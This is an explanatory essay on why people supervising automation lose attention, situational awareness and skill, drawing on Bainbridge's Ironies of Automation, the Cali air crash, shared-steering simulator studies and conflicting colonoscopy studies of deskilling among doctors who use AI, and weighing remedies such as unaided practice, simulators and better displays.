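A legally required stop button helps only if the person beside it notices a problem, understands what is happening and still has the skill to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation weakens these abilities, with examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The process is usually behaving strangely when that happens, so operators need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

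A takeover succeeds only if three things go right:

P(success) = P(notice) · P(understand in time) · P(act correctly)

where each probability assumes that the previous step went well. Suppose an operator notices half of all failures, understands 80% of those in time and handles 90% of those correctly. They then succeed in 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 36% of cases. Perfect training in handling failures would raise this only to 40%, while an alarm that raised the chance of noticing to 95% would raise it to 68%.

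### How attention, awareness and skill fade

Operators can lose attention within a single shift. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly and a pump speeds up to keep the level constant, the level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit.

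*Complacency* is the habit of checking a machine less because it has worked well so far. It is unclear how much this affects drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that the pattern was not consistent.

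Even someone who is paying attention may have lost track of the current state. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act without that preparation.

Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The highly experienced crew entered "R" into the flight computer, meaning a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more minutes to work out what had happened. They then steered back towards their course but kept descending, apparently without realising how close the ground was. Their display showed the route clearly but not the terrain below it.

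Skill fades more slowly than attention. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who only monitors for a long time can become inexperienced again. They also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

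Some operators never learn the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute because people forget knowledge they have never used.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In an early experiment on this question, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, they made decisions more slowly in the conditions where they understood the situation less well. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of that understanding, probably because they had been working things out for themselves instead of passively receiving the answers.

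Later experiments mostly had similar results. In 18 that compared different degrees of automation, performance was generally better with more automation while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean that every step up in automation improved performance). In the nine that measured how people performed after a complete breakdown, they generally did worse when there had been more automation (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation with more automation (−0.29), though two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found the opposite.

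The drop in performance after a breakdown looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing or recommending actions (−0.90). People often cite this result to argue that machines should inform people but not decide for them. But only two of the experiments that included this change measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is weak support for a general rule. Most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that studies of this kind can predict what happens in complex workplaces, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

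A person who makes the decisions may still not be ready to take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a control task in which the work was divided between person and computer in various ways. They recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Endsley reports that recovery was slowest when people had queued tasks in advance for the computer to carry out. They had made every decision, but were no longer following events when the failure came. Someone who approves an AI agent's plan and then turns to other work is in a similar position.

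### Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether staying involved in steering helps drivers catch failures. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. In one mode, driver and machine both turned the wheel throughout. In the other, the machine steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take control. On every automated drive, the machine at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

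Drivers intervened more often and reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster when they shared the steering. They also left more time before a possible collision, by 0.35 standard deviations. The time left before a collision is probably the better guide to safety. George and colleagues identified the driver's response differently in the two modes, which could explain part of the large gap in reaction times.

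The results agree with those of the experiment Abbink cited in the debate on shared driving, but this experiment tested awareness more than long-term attention. Each drive lasted under two minutes, every automated drive contained a failure, and the researchers had warned participants to expect mistakes. Real drivers may go months without seeing the automation fail. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

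Drivers' sense of control was a poor indicator of their readiness to take over. Slower reactions were associated with higher ratings of having enough control. Complacency could explain this, although average ratings were higher in the shared mode, where people reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make the driver feel more in control.

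### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the system on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

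The share of unaided examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

If this effect is real, it also affects how trials of the AI should be interpreted. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working unaided because they used AI on other patients, part of that gain would come from their decline.

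But the study can't establish that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Advanced adenomas, which matter most, were found at nearly the same rate per examination as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming AI alone.

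*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
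|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The statistical range for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't improve these doctors' results while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline may be temporary.

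This would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Decades of experience are unlikely to disappear in three months, but a doctor could quickly get used to waiting for the machine to mark a spot. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. If the cause is a change in viewing habits, doctors may recover soon after they stop using the system, but patients they examine before then may still get worse examinations.

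### Does advice protect skill better than automation?

In both colonoscopy studies, the AI only advised. The doctor moved the camera, judged each marked spot and decided what to remove. If the Polish result is correct, keeping the decisions and the controls does not protect every skill a task requires. The doctors seem to have become worse at searching, which the AI had partly taken over.

Bainbridge was sceptical of computer advice for a similar reason. Someone who follows a computer's instructions reacts more slowly than someone who works out the sequence alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". So advice protects a skill only to the extent that the person still exercises it. For example, a baker who estimates tomorrow's demand before comparing it with the suggested order still practises forecasting, while one who copies the suggestion does not.

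That second way of working takes more work for the operator. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aid made results worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Advice may also improve performance without teaching anything. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed they did no better than before. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. But it is a retrospective study of only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

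Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. However, doctors might have improved over three years even without AI.

People can learn from advice, as the kitchen experiment showed, but the players there still had to plan every move themselves and could see within minutes whether the tip had helped. A doctor whose screen marks polyps has much less to work out, and may never find out about an unmarked polyp they missed.

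### What it costs to stay ready

| Remedy | Effort for the person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the controls throughout | Constant input | Faster reactions and more time before a collision in the simulator study by George and colleagues |
| Regular work without help | The whole task, part of the time | Detection still fell among Polish doctors who worked this way |
| Simulator practice | Training time away from the job | Recommended by Bainbridge, who gives no measured benefit |
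| Help only on request | Deciding when to ask | Smaller gains than automatic help in the chess-club experiment described earlier |
| Handing back whole phases of work | Time to catch up at each handover | No direct comparison in these studies |
| Displays of the machine's state and intent | Attention to the display | No clear effect across the 18 experiments, which were too few to rule one out |

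Regular unaided work is the most obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift, and Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, recommend regular training and manual problem-solving for the same reason. The Polish doctors did more unaided work than most schemes would offer. In the months after the AI arrived, about 47% of the examinations in the study were unaided, but detection in those examinations was still lower than before. Practice may maintain a skill without restoring the attention that goes with it. Practice might work better if people learned how their unaided results compared with their earlier ones, so they could notice a decline.

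Operators lose less time to catching up when their unaided work comes in fewer, longer periods. Suppose an operator needs 15 minutes to get a feel for the process. Six 20-minute turns at manual control would include 90 minutes of catching up, while a single two-hour turn would include only 15. This favours handing back whole phases, such as an entire start-up procedure, over scattered steps. A whole phase also lets the operator see how early decisions affect later ones. But the operator's mistakes during that time have real consequences, so the best phases to hand back are those in which mistakes do little harm.

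Simulators avoid that risk and can show people rare failures. A very simple one can teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, and objects to training people to follow procedures when their job is to handle what the procedures leave out.

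A good display can help a person understand a failure faster, provided it shows what they need to know to take over. The display at Cali was clear but left out the terrain. In the driving study, some participants said that gentle forces on the steering wheel helped them understand what the car was about to do without looking at anything. Strong forces had the opposite effect. Bainbridge adds that when a person has to follow a computer's decisions, the computer should use a method and speed the person can keep up with, even if another method would be more efficient. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

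Some operators want to practise manual control for its own sake. At one plant Bainbridge knew, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She points out that a job consisting only of monitoring is boring but carries great responsibility, and gives operators no chance to gain the skill that the responsibility requires. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of intervening.

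### When a late takeover is worse than none

All these remedies help only if a person who is ready to take over has time to act. Bainbridge argues that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, as it can in some nuclear reactors, even an operator who had been following the process closely could not respond in time. The response then has to be automatic, however expensive that is.

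Suppose a car's emergency system avoids a crash in 70% of cases. A driver who gets control ten seconds before the danger avoids it in 80% of cases, and one who gets it two seconds before avoids it in 30%. The system should then hand over control when ten seconds are left, but not when only two are. A rule that always gives the driver final control would cause 40 more crashes per 100 short-notice cases.

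If a failure requires more actions than a person can manage in the time available, Bainbridge suggests that the machine do some of them and the operator do the rest from heavily practised routines. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine can shut the process down, giving people time to investigate. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, because someone or something has to keep it stable.

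An automatic response helps only if the machine detects that something is wrong. In the study by George and colleagues, the machine failed to do so, and only the driver could save the motorcyclist. If a car uses the same faulty information about the road for both steering and emergency braking, both will fail. The emergency system therefore needs its own way to detect danger, such as a separate sensor.

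People who are excluded from the last two seconds of a task can still decide whether to use the machine, where, at what speed and with how much margin for error, since these decisions don't require quick reactions. Bainbridge advises against building a plant if a very fast failure would have unacceptable consequences and nobody can build a reliable automatic response to it.
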